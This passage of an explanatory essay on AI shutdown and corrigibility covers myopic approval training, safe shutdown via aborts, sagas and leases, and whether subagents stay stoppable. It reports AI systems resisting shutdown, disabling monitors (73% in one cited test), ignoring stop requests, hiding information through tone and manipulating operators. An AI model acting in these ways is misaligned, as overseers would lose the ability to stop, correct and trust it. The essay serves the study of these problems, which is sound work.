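An overseer who doesn't know that the machine needs servicing won't approve of servicing it, so the agent will skip it. The overseer could ask the agent to explain each action before rating it. That might reveal the wear, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step cheating more likely.

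Waiting to see what happens before rewarding the agent undermines the method. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone. Similarly, an overseer who rated the agent's work only after step 15 would give it a reason to hide a breakdown as well as to prevent one. A prediction market can bring back the same problem, because traders may foresee that a trick will earn a high reward without pointing out that it is a trick.

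In the safest kind of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer judges whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task personally. They consider this too restrictive for most purposes and usually prefer an overseer who assumes the agent will carry on. But the safest kind suits an agent that is about to be switched off, because the owner will have to take over. The future-task method assumes a perfect successor, whereas this overseer can consider what someone who has never read the machine's manual would do next.

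MONA may also reduce performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game that experts first took for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems whose plans people might not understand. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

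### Who has to predict the long run

AI safety researchers disagree about whether one-step training solves a problem or only makes people do the predicting instead. Critics point out that in ordinary training a person only has to recognise a good result. Someone training a Go program can reward it for winning, and the program works out which moves helped. In one-step training, the trainer would have to know how good each move was before approving it, which would make it hard to train a program that plays better than the trainer.

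Defenders reply that nobody can wait a century to find out whether the water is safe, so someone has to predict it. They would rather give that job to a trusted person than to an agent that may have other aims. The person can have help, such as a debate between AIs, so the overseer and helpers together may be more capable than the agent they judge. The billion-dollar example also supports the defenders, since it relies on a plan being easier to check than to invent. Carlsmith accepts that some important tasks may be too hard even to check, and that other developers may get better results by training agents directly on long-term goals.

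The critics also have a mathematical argument. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. An ordinary agent with discount factor γ would make the same choices if its reward were

R = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Each reward subtracts the approval for the best next action, and an agent that adds up future rewards puts it back. Every approval scheme therefore has an ordinary reward scheme that favours the same behaviour. If the approval tracks long-run effects, an agent may have to reason about those effects to earn it. Both sides accept that one-step training can produce an agent that thinks far ahead.

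This equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own rewards. In the gridworld, the agent could do so by blocking the camera, and ordinary training and MONA then led to different behaviour. Defenders also expect mistakes in approval to do less damage. A small mistake in an ordinary reward can give a disastrous plan the highest reward, whereas a mistaken overseer would usually have to approve such a plan step by step. Critics answer that an overseer who can train a very capable agent has to imagine its plans in detail, and may be persuaded by them.

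Much of the dispute is about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. They can for many delayed harms. A workshop owner, for example, can approve of servicing machines on schedule, stopping programs that nobody needs and setting aside money for orders, without making a new forecast each time. The critics' objection is more serious for unfamiliar latent risks, because no established rule covers them and the overseer may not know what to ask.

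### Forbidding harm and promoting good

Giving the agent itself a stake in the aftermath weakens the safety argument for bounded agents, since an agent that gains from later events may also gain from controlling them. How much depends on the terminal value. If the owner inspects the machine at step 10 and gives a fixed reward of 5 for a completed service, the agent can't get more reward by gaining influence over step 11. If the terminal value is the owner's expected profit over the next year, the agent can raise it by hoarding parts or tying customers into long contracts. Using an estimate of the agent's own future reward as the terminal value creates a similar motive, because the agent can usually expect more reward from states where it has more control.

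A prohibition on causing later harm may avoid some of this. Carlsmith notes that "the drinking water next year is not poisoned" is a much broader target than "my company makes a billion dollars" by then. Most things an agent might do, including nothing, leave the water clean, so the agent rarely needs special influence to meet the requirement.

However, the wording of the requirement matters. An agent that has to make sure nobody ever poisons the water must guard against other people too, so it has a reason to seize the waterworks if doing so would cut the chance of poisoning from 2% to 1%. If it is instead forbidden to take any action it expects to poison the water, it has no such reason, because it can comply by leaving the waterworks alone.

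The prohibition also needs a threshold, because almost every action carries some risk and the agent might otherwise never act. But a limit of one in a million per action would allow a thousand actions that each add a risk of one in two million, for a total risk of about one in two thousand. The designer would need to limit the total as well.

Open commitments are harder to cover, because doing nothing can break a promise. Once the agent has taken the customer's money at step 9, somebody has to act by step 12. A rule that forbids the agent to let a promise fail gives the agent a reason to resist an owner who wants to switch it off at step 11, before the delivery is made. The rule works better if it applies when the agent accepts the order. The agent could then take the money only if it immediately set aside the 2 for the delivery and left instructions that someone else could follow, so the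 owner could switch it off afterwards without putting the delivery at risk.

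## What a complete shutdown has to include

An agent that has set aside the money for a delivery and left instructions is easy to switch off partway through a task. Most work is harder to interrupt. For example, a machine may be in pieces on the workshop floor, and the customer may have already turned down another supplier. Designers therefore have to decide what an agent must stop, undo or pass on before it counts as shut down.

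### A half-finished building

Soares and colleagues begin with an agent that runs on a single computer and has barely affected the outside world. It can save its state to disk and turn off the power. The shutdown goal, U_S, can then simply assign a high value if the agent's last action counts as a shutdown and a low value otherwise.

A harder case is an agent that has started to put up a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery the moment someone presses the shutdown button, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

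A site engineer would probably choose something in between, such as lowering a crane's load and then stopping. That takes a few minutes, but it might leave an unsupported wall that falls in the next storm. Whoever writes U_S would have to say which unfinished structures are safe to leave, including those in projects nobody has thought of yet.

A long clean-up also weakens the shutdown. People usually press the button because they think something is wrong with the agent, yet they would have to rely on it to control the machinery during two days of demolition. Even a flawless U_S wouldn't remove this danger, because an agent that was wrong about which walls carry weight would still be wrong during the demolition.

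Soares and colleagues are particularly wary of any shutdown policy that has the agent dispose of dangerous materials. They expect it to invite what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent that must leave no solvent on the site could pour it into a river. The designer could forbid that, but would then have to list everything else the agent mustn't damage.

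Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, says that U_S should make the agent suspend itself safely to disk, and perhaps abort its plans, without leaving a hidden copy to pursue the old goal. The agent should also not take over all the matter in the universe to make sure that it stays off. Requiring certainty that the agent stays off encourages this takeover, while too weak a definition of shutdown allows the hidden copy.

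The owner can check that the work has stopped by having the agent do nothing for a while before anyone cuts the power. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, proposes a quiescent period in which the agent's utility depends on not doing any of its former work. This gives it a reason to call off its machines and subcontractors while it can still reach them, and the owner can watch whether they stop. An hour of inactivity wouldn't reveal a program scheduled to start next month, though, or a worn bearing in an idle machine.

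### Plans that can be aborted at any time

A suspended agent can leave processes it started still running. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes shutdown from abort with the example of an AI that has to paint a car pink and does it by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button makes the AI suspend itself, but the machines may carry on. If the AI starts with one machine and the number doubles every hour, there are 1,024 when it stops after ten hours and more than a million ten hours later. An abort button makes all the machines, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves with as little further action by the AI as possible.

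The AI has to prepare for an abort when it designs the machines. If the plan is aborted at any point, the steps already carried out and the abort itself should together have as little effect on the world as possible. The fourth requirement in *Corrigibility* is weaker. It covers only whether the AI's creations obey shutdown commands, so a million machines lying idle in the paint would satisfy it.

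The abort also has to be extremely reliable. If each of a million machines has a one in a million chance of ignoring the command, one machine survives on average, and one is enough to restart the replication. It would be better to use ordinary paint, and Arbital's *Low impact* expresses the hope that an agent trying to keep its side effects small would avoid self-replicating machines.

That article also shows how hard it is to define a small effect. An AI that has to cure cancer with minimum impact might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. An abort that had to cancel everything a plan had already done could cause a similar problem. If someone stopped the AI after it had cured half the patients, it would minimise its total effect by making those patients ill again.

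Yudkowsky's later list of principles for a limited AI avoids this. The list comes from his fiction, and a reader reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. It calls for an off-switch in each of the AI's designs and strategies, so that people can abort them separately or together "and then get low impact beyond that point". On this wording, an abort only has to limit later impact. The cured patients stay cured, and a car half painted pink stays that way. The half-finished building also stays standing, so its owner still has to decide what to do with it.

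Other principles on the list reduce how much there is to abort. The AI's task should have limits in space, time and effort, because an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron, with no limit on how long to keep it full, may flood the workshop. Where possible, separate copies of the AI should carry out separate stages, and none should look beyond the end of its own stage. But a separate component should check whether a one-day solution has effects over the next year. It outputs only yes or no, and the AI doesn't use that output to shape its solutions.

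The list therefore includes a short horizon and an abort command in the same design, although they are separate ways to deal with harm left behind. The yes-or-no check could also warn the owner about the neglected machine without giving the agent any stake in step 15.

In a reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, the post in which Yudkowsky announced the list, Paul Christiano doubts that such lists are useful but agrees that a good shutdown includes cleaning up. He ranks an agent that turns off itself and its other systems above one that turns itself off but leaves them running. He ranks both above an agent that deliberately leaves debris and fails to keep people from giving it a low reward. He worries about an agent that leaves debris and completely succeeds in preventing a low reward, because it would score as well as the one that cleaned up. Rewarding cleanup can therefore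 work only if somebody is able to check whether the agent did it.

### Putting things back

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a construction robot that has orders to fill a pothole. It repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They propose two kinds of rule for such an agent, where C is any condition the designer cares about:

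- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, it is still true after every action
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it is true again after the last action, unless the goal itself requires otherwise

A software agent might have a dont-disturb rule against deleting files that have no backup, and a restore rule that any compressed file it opens must end up compressed again. Dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's orders, so the agent refuses a job that requires deleting such a file. Restore rules rank below the orders, so the agent goes ahead with a job even if the only way to do it leaves a file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" if it keeps dont-disturb rules and "tidy" if it keeps restore rules.

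To make a tidy plan, the agent first plans its job without considering the mess. It then goes through its planned actions and adds a clean-up goal for each restore rule they break. Wiping a counter may drop crumbs on the floor, so the agent checks the clean-up actions too. If it can't achieve one clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

This works well if most actions are easy to reverse, which Weld and Etzioni found to be true of computer files and kitchens. But the agent ignores mess when it chooses how to do the job, so it may pick a method whose mess nobody can clean up even when a clean method is available. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent is the only cause of change and knows exactly what its actions will do. On a building site, the agent would have to work out which changes were its own.

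A tidy plan may still be unsafe to interrupt. The restore rule applies only after the last action, and the planner adds the clean-up once the main job is settled. In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, the agent uncompresses a file, prints it and compresses it again. If someone stops the agent after it prints, the file stays uncompressed. To be abortable in Yudkowsky's sense, the plan would need a short route to an acceptable state from every point in it.

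A restore rule can also cover an open commitment. Suppose C is the condition that no customer has paid for goods the workshop hasn't delivered. In the ten-step example, C is true until the agent takes the customer's money at step 9. A tidy agent would then have to deliver the goods or return the money before it finished. But the designer has to think of this rule beforehand, and returning the money may not be enough.

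### Commitments to other people

If the agent refunds the 3 the customer paid, the workshop's accounts balance, but the customer may still be worse off because a supplier who was available at step 9 may be fully booked by step 12. People start to rely on a promise as soon as they accept it, so cancelling it later doesn't put them back where they were. An agent that withdraws from every agreement when it shuts down could do more harm than one that leaves a machine running.

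*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry information from one task to the next. It classes payments, messages, deleted files and records in other organisations' systems as external commitments. These often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own what it changed. Only 27 of the works provide any way to reverse an agent's actions, while 200 deal with how agents store new information. The researchers describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a full census.

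Even suspending an agent to disk can cause trouble if it deals with other people. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restarted from a saved copy can cause a payment to be made twice. The agent rewrites its requests slightly differently, so the outside service may treat them as new. A safe suspension therefore has to include a record of what the agent has already sent, which it can check when it resumes.

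Database engineers had a similar problem with jobs that take a long time. If a job holds on to its records until it has finished, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, propose splitting the job into a sequence of shorter transactions, T(1) to T(n), that can run in between other people's. Each one has a compensating transaction, C(1) to C(n), that makes up for it. The system guarantees that either the whole job finishes or the compensating transactions repair the part already done. If the job fails after step k, the sequence is

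T(1), T(2), …, T(k), C(k), …, C(2), C(1)

If an agent arranging a trip has booked a flight and a hotel when its owner stops it before it can hire a car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The owner still loses any fee the airline keeps, say 40. Because each booking takes effect before the whole trip is settled, another traveller may also have found the hotel full and gone elsewhere. Compensating transactions, such as these cancellations, repair the situation as far as they can, but they can't undo everything that has already happened.

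Several recent designs apply sagas to AI agents. *SagaLLM* (2025), a system for planning with several language models, saves the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each action, so it can compensate for an action even if the agent that took it is no longer available. This helps with shutdown because the owner doesn't have to keep a suspect agent running to clean up after itself.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model for the details a compensating action needs, and that the model may make them up. A made-up booking number could cancel a stranger's hotel room. RAC works from a log instead, according to the summary in *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on running agents with limited permissions.

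A log helps only if it shows clearly what the agent has done. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system that waits for each outside action to finish before starting the next. If someone aborts the job, the system compensates for the finished actions in reverse order. This is slower than running several actions at once, but at most one action can be in progress when the job stops.

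That one action can still cause problems. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from an outside service doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the agent stops just after it sends a payment, the owner may not know whether there is anything to refund. The same paper notes that a compensating action needs its own permissions and can itself fail.

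An owner who distrusts an agent will want to withdraw its access to bank accounts and booking systems immediately, but that could also block the refunds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests that permission to act should include permission to compensate if the conditions for the action no longer hold. The owner could give the permission to compensate to a separate program that the agent can't control, then cut off the agent and still be able to pay people back.

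According to the same paper, nobody can unsend an email, whatever permissions they have, and when several agents have been working at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For example, if agent A has booked a room and agent B has invited thirty people to it, cancelling only the room makes things worse.

Designers can reduce such problems by leaving the irreversible steps until last. The travel agent could reserve a hotel with free cancellation before it buys a non-refundable ticket, and send invitations only when both are confirmed. An interruption would then usually come while the plans are still cheap to cancel. However, somebody else may buy the last seat while the agent waits.

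### Leases and cancellation

Compensation depends on somebody acting after the agent has stopped. A lease avoids this dependence because the system lets a program run only for a fixed time, and the program ends when the time is up unless someone renews the lease.

Suppose the workshop's monitoring program runs on a four-step lease, and the agent last renews it at the end of step 10. The program stops after step 14, and the owner loses 2 instead of the 10 they lost when nobody noticed the program until step 30.

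Leases suit an agent that is indifferent to what happens after its episode. Such an agent won't use a step to stop the monitor, but it also gains nothing by renewing a lease that will run out after the episode ends. The lease then expires without any action from the agent, and the owner gets a clean stop.

For this to work, the computer that hosts the program has to enforce the lease, and the agent must not be able to leave behind another program that keeps renewing it. Stopping must also be safe. A lease would be a bad way to control a crane's brake or a cold store's cooling system, because one missed renewal could cause the harm the owner fears.

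Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation for a service that hosts AI agents, describes something close to a lease. The service removes an idle agent from memory after roughly 70 to 140 seconds. An agent with work to do resets this timer by sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The recommended version stops the heartbeat when the work finishes or fails.

The agent's scheduled tasks stay in storage and can start it running again months later. The documentation describes such an agent as existing continuously but running only occasionally. An owner who sees no activity therefore can't conclude that the agent is off, and a complete shutdown also has to cancel its scheduled tasks.

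Passing cancellation from parent tasks to child tasks stops work that is already under way. The system keeps a record of which task started which. When the owner cancels a task, the system sends the command to that task's children, then to their children, and so on. The first task counts as finished only when all the others have reported that they have stopped. If it ended earlier and the record was lost, the system could not determine where to send the remaining commands.

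Cloudflare's example of an agent that manages a project shows why a shutdown should stop outside work before deleting the records needed to find it. During the project, the agent starts software tests on an outside service and launches deployments that run separately. When the project ends, its closing routine cancels every scheduled task, marks the project complete and permanently deletes the agent and all its data. That is reasonable if the work is finished. But the routine has no step for stopping tests or deployments, so an owner who used it halfway through could leave them running and would delete the reference numbers needed to find them. The documentation advises saving any data that people may need later.

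Tyler wants an agent to count the machines it has made as part of its own body and switch them off when it shuts down. Subcontractors are independent, so the agent should keep track of them and tell them to stop work. They may then want payment for work already done, and may have to notify their own staff and suppliers. Cancelling one commitment can therefore create others that outlast the agent.

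### Handing over

For some commitments, the best outcome is that somebody else keeps them. At step 11, with 2 set aside for the delivery, the owner does better by sending the goods than by refunding the customer, and the customer gets what was promised. To do that, the owner needs to know that the order exists, when it is due and where the money is.

Cloudflare's documentation describes how an agent can save a short note before it goes to sleep, recording what it is waiting for and what to do if that succeeds or fails. The note is meant for the agent when it wakes, but a person could work from it too. A plan that marks each step as finished or pending serves the same purpose.

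The agent should keep these records up to date while it works. If it writes them only after someone presses the shutdown button, the owner has to leave it running and trust what it writes. An automatic log of payments and messages is safer than the agent's own account, since an episode-bounded agent has no reason to mention a problem that will appear after the episode ends.

With such records, the owner doesn't have to choose one kind of shutdown in advance. If an immediate stop is safe, the owner can halt the agent first and then decide which processes to abort, which changes to reverse and which promises to keep.

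| | What it leaves behind | Continued activity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: the agent stops at once | Everything as it stands, including lingering processes, half-built structures and open commitments | None from the agent, but the owner has to find and deal with what remains |
| Abort: the agent and everything it has started stop, with little further effect | Finished and half-finished work, and any promises that the plan included no way to cancel | A short burst, if the agent built in the means beforehand |
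| Restore: the agent or someone else returns what it changed to its earlier condition | Irreversible changes, used-up resources and the losses of people who relied on cancelled promises | Seconds for a compressed file, hours or days for a building |
| Hand over: someone else takes on the unfinished work | The work and the commitments, with someone responsible for them | Little from the agent if its records are up to date, but its successor must carry on until the last commitment is met |

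## Whether subagents can be made to inherit the duty to stop

When an owner cancels a task, a well-built system can pass the command to every program the task started. But a program that ignores the command keeps running, and an agent that writes its own subagents decides how they respond. The fourth of Soares and colleagues' requirements is that the agent should have a reason to build only subagents that obey. Since 2015, some researchers have tried to supply that reason by changing how the agent plans, expecting that it would then build stoppable subagents. Others have written a rule about subagents into the design.

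### Preparing for a stop without influencing it

An agent with Armstrong's correction doesn't meet this requirement, because it plans its early actions as if nobody will press the button. Carey and Everitt analyse an alternative called causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor (2016). The agent still gains nothing by influencing the button, but its plan has to do well in a world where someone presses it:

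value of a plan = E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Here "do" marks an intervention. The agent imagines that someone outside its control sets the button to that position, whatever the agent has done beforehand.

On the construction site, machinery that obeys the stop command scores 100 + 0 = 100, while machinery that ignores it scores 101 − 1000 = −899, so the agent builds machinery that obeys. It has no reason to guard the button, since neither term of the score depends on how likely a press is. Unlike an agent with Armstrong's correction, it also has no reason to build an arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. An intervention doesn't affect the coin, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

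The formula gives equal weight to the worlds with and without a press. If a designer instead gave them weights of q and 1 − q, the agent would choose obedient machinery whenever q was above one in 1,001. An uncorrected agent has the same threshold for the actual chance of a press, but it can lower that chance. The designer sets q, so a causally indifferent agent can't change it.

Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this result. Suppose U_S deducts k if anything is still running after the person presses the button. If at least one plan is certain to obey, then for a large enough k the agent will choose such a plan. To prove that the person is also safe, they assume that the agent's best plan leaves the person able to judge when to press the button, and that shutting down does no harm on balance.

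The proof can require a very large k. If the normal job is worth at most 101 and some machinery has a one in a thousand chance of ignoring the command, k must exceed 202,000. The agent would then give up a project worth 100 to avoid that machinery. This comes close to the obedience "at all costs" that Soares and colleagues rejected. If every useful plan carries a small risk of disobedience, the agent will do nothing useful. A smaller k would let it accept some risk, but the theorem would no longer guarantee obedience.

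The proof covers subagents only because Carey and Everitt define a complete shutdown in a way that makes the deduction apply to any subagent still running. They don't say what counts as a subagent.

Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to tell anyone what it has built. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent's task reward favours manipulating its operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. A causally indifferent agent manipulates the operator, who is worse off on average than if the agent had shut down immediately. In the workshop, such an agent would give its monitoring program a working off switch, but the owner might never find out that the program was running.

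### Ranked values and the spawn action

Nayebi starts from the off-switch game, a model in which an assistant can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If it waits, the person replies "on" to let the action go ahead or "off" to shut the assistant down. In the multi-step version, the assistant can also spawn a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt, and the state of the game includes a list of all active subagents.

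The assistant is corrigible in this game if it meets four conditions in every round until shutdown:

1. If either side chooses "off", the game enters a permanent shutdown state.
2. The assistant doesn't disable, hide or press the switch, and its moves don't reduce human control more than doing nothing would.
3. Every subagent it spawns meets conditions 1 to 3 in all later rounds.
4. Within these limits, it pursues its task.

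Condition 3 refers to itself, so it also covers the subagents of subagents, however long the chain becomes.

The assistant's score is a weighted sum of five values. In descending order of weight, these are waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights differ enough that the assistant won't sacrifice its safety values for the task. Suppose the weights are 50, 24, 23, 22 and 1, and the task score lies between −10 and 10. Acting without approval changes the score for waiting from +1 to −1, which lowers the assistant's total by 100. It could gain at most 88 in return (46 from truthfulness, 22 from low impact and 20 from the task), so it waits.

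Creating a subagent is an action like any other, so the assistant asks for approval first. The owner of the workshop would therefore hear about the monitoring program before it started, but would still have to judge whether it was safe. Creating a hundred subagents would also require a hundred approvals.

Nayebi stipulates that every spawned process receives the same five values, and expects designers to hard-wire this. The ranking doesn't make the subagents corrigible. The main theorem for the multi-step game limits the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, but doesn't separately limit the chance that a subagent disobeys. If a programming error let the assistant spawn a process with different values, the theorem could still hold for the assistant while its subagent ignored the switch, unless the measure of impact detected the problem.

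The theorem is also hard to apply to long tasks. An assistant that skips approval now might collect more reward in later rounds, so the ranking is reliable only if later rewards count for little. Nayebi can meet all the conditions by adjusting the weights only if the discount factor γ is below one third, and sometimes it must be lower still. For less steep discounting, the proof relies on capping the rewards. The effect of small errors in the assistant's learned values or planning also grows quickly. With γ = 1/4 and ten rounds, the limit on the chance of failure includes the factor

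1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

The errors would have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee much.

Inspecting each new subagent can't replace inheritance in every case. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. For any computer program, the proof constructs an agent that breaks them if and only if the program eventually finishes. A procedure that could judge every such agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible.

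The result concerns arbitrary agents, so an engineer can still prove that a particular monitor stops when its lease runs out. An owner could let the agent start only programs with such a proof. Nayebi doubts that people will accept such restrictions, and shows that inspecting an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. But a thousand-step inspection would miss a monitor that starts ignoring the off switch at step 1,001.

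### A penalty for creating unsafe agents

Hudson transforms an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, including shutdown. The agent first gets the option to refuse any update freely, which removes its reason to put effort into blocking updates in other ways. It then receives the reward that each action would have earned had the agent refused the update, plus a small bonus for accepting. It therefore chooses the same actions as before, but accepts the updates.

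This transformation doesn't secure stoppable subagents. The agent values each action as if nobody will ever stop it, so it would again value the obedient machinery at 100 and the other kind at 101. Hudson adds a penalty to cover the agents it creates:

reward = Q(s, a₀) − δ_P × [a creates an unsafe agent] + δ × [the agent accepts updates]

Q(s, a₀) is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a in state s while refusing updates. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. An unsafe agent is one whose goal isn't corrigible or gives it a reason to create other unsafe agents. The penalty δ_P must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of Q. If those values are 101 and 0, a penalty of 102 reduces the value of the unstoppable machinery to −1, which is worse than building nothing.

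The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of its subagents. Otherwise, it might see little value in a corrigible subagent, because people could redirect the subagent to other work. Since the agent can refuse, it values the subagent as if nobody will redirect it, and then accepts updates to the subagent to get the bonus.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal never favours an action that creates an unsafe agent, and that it does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. The first result follows almost directly from the size of the penalty. The second result measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty, so it does not count what the agent gives up by avoiding unsafe subagents. On the construction site the agent gives up only 1, but if every available subagent were unsafe, it would have to do the whole job without subagents.

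The proof assumes that the designer knows which actions create unsafe agents. Hudson leaves a full definition for later work and suggests that, for now, designers could count training a neural network on an incorrigible goal as such an action. The workshop's monitoring program is an ordinary script, so this definition would miss it. The agent would also escape the penalty if it gave the work to another company's agent. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties for unstoppable machinery therefore applies here too.

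Hudson's experiments test whether agents accept updates to themselves, but don't cover the extension to subagents. In one simulated grid, an agent passed through a square that usually triggered a shutdown request. Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in about nine out of ten runs, compared with fewer than one in ten for agents trained in other ways. In another test, three language models wrote code under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. With instructions based on the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%.

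### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's motive to resist shutdown by making it indifferent to how long it runs. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is its whole run up to shutdown. It may prefer earning 10 in ten steps to earning 9 in ten steps, but it has no preference between any six-step run and any ten-step run.

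Suppose the workshop's agent earns 1 per step and will stop after either six or ten steps. It can spend one step blocking the off switch, which lowers the chance of an early stop from 90% to 10%. The payoffs are:

| | Stops after 6 steps | Stops after 10 steps | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 6 | 10 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 |
| Blocks the switch | 5 | 9 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 |

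An ordinary agent blocks the switch because doing so raises its expected earnings. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each length. Blocking the switch would earn it 1 less at either length, so it leaves the switch alone.

In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way to collect coins on a simulated grid, where pressing a button gave the agent more time. The trained agents divided their runs almost evenly between the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

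This training makes the agent indifferent to its own shutdown, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to build subagents that can be stopped. If building unstoppable ones leaves the agent with 1 more unit of reward however long it runs, it will build them. The agent may also have a reason to keep its subagents running, because stopping one can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent and a subagent each add 1 unit per step to that reward. The owner wants to stop the subagent after step 3, and the agent can prevent this by giving up one step of its own work. By interfering, the agent gains 3 units and loses 1 if it runs for six steps, and gains 7 and loses 1 if it runs for ten, so it does better by interfering at either length.

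Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI agent to create another is to copy itself, and an exact copy would have the same preferences. To make a capable subagent with different preferences, the agent would probably have to set up a training process and solve its own alignment problem. People could also watch for this more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

This is a good reply if subagents are copies that each control only their own off switch. If one copy's earnings count towards another's goal, the two could still protect each other from shutdown. The reply also doesn't cover programs an agent can write in a few lines, such as the monitor, or existing agents it can hire.

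Thorstad's main criticism of the proposal is that it makes agents less useful. He considers a grid where the agent normally has two steps, but can press a button to get three more and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one trained to be indifferent to how long it runs often doesn't, however many coins the extra time would bring. This could also weaken Thornley's reply, because if indifferent subagents do less work, an agent has a reason to look for subagents of another kind, even if copying itself is easier.

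Copying also reproduces any weakness in the original. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of software tasks and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. On one set of tasks, they failed to comply 3.6% of the time on average. If ten copies each failed independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would carry on would be about 31%.

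A subagent may also receive its stop command from another program, so it needs to know whether the command is genuine. If it obeyed every stop message, an outsider could easily disable it. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, most models became less likely to comply on both sets of tasks compared. They also hid false stop requests in files and database results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of them, but it often ignored genuine requests too.

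### A simpler disposition or a separate rule

Some researchers expect a well-designed agent to keep its subagents under control without a special rule. Holtman assumes that capable agents will usually want subagents they can stop and redirect, even if the controls have some downside, because plans change. Goldstein and Robinson similarly expect an AI to want safe subagents. If this is right, designers can concentrate on the agent's attitude to its own shutdown.

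In one of Holtman's simulations, the design alone doesn't produce this result. After a stop command, the agents have a reason to prevent further production of petrol cars. But their reward function counts only complete cars, so they have no such reason to install an off switch in a subagent that makes only petrol engines. Holtman relies on the agents' general interest in control to give them a reason to install one.

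An agent's interest in controlling its subagents may not help the owner, because the agent can keep that control to itself. It may be the only one that can send a subagent the stop command. In that case, if the owner switches off the agent before it sends the command, the subagent keeps running. An episode-bounded agent near its last step also gains little from being able to redirect a subagent later.

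Another argument for the simpler approach is that agents may care about what people want. Thorstad points out that such an agent could treat a shutdown request as evidence that people may have seen a danger it missed. It could then decide that its subagents should stop too. But on the construction site, the agent chooses its machinery before anyone makes a request, so concern for people would help only if the agent anticipated the request and prepared for it.

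The proofs for causal indifference, ranked values and Hudson's transformation all include subagents explicitly, in the definition of shutdown, the spawn action or the list of penalised actions. None proves that subagents will be stoppable from the agent's attitude to its own shutdown alone. This favours a separate provision for subagents, though it needn't be a list of forbidden actions. Carey and Everitt's approach makes the agent responsible for making sure that everything has stopped, so it could cover machinery the designer had never thought of, provided the agent recognised it as a subagent.

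### Copies, scripts and people

The provision still has to say which things count as subagents. A copy of the agent is the clearest case. Nayebi's spawn action includes any process started from model weights or source code, so it covers both a copy and a script. Hudson's temporary definition leaves out both, because neither copying a model nor writing a script trains a neural network. Leaving out the copy does no harm if the copy is already corrigible, but the script may have no off switch.

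Agents that already exist are harder to classify. If the workshop's agent asks another company's agent to monitor the machine, it hasn't created anything, yet the monitoring may continue after the workshop's agent shuts down. Carey and Everitt mention such outsourcing as one reason switching off a system may not be enough. The workshop's agent can't change the other company's program, but it could choose a service that the owner can cancel.

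A hired person could do the same monitoring and send the same bill. A person can't be given an off switch, so a rule that covers contractors would have to govern the terms on which the agent hires them. For example, it could require a contract that lets the owner end the work at a day's notice. The contractor might still finish the day or claim payment for it, so the owner couldn't expect an immediate stop.

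The agent might also persuade an engineer that the monitor is essential. There may be no contract to cancel, and the engineer may restart the program if the owner stops it. Nayebi's value for truthfulness would prevent the agent from lying to the engineer, but Nayebi notes that a true message can leave out crucial information. Carey and Everitt's conditions protect the operator's judgement about shutdown but allow some other manipulation. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power.

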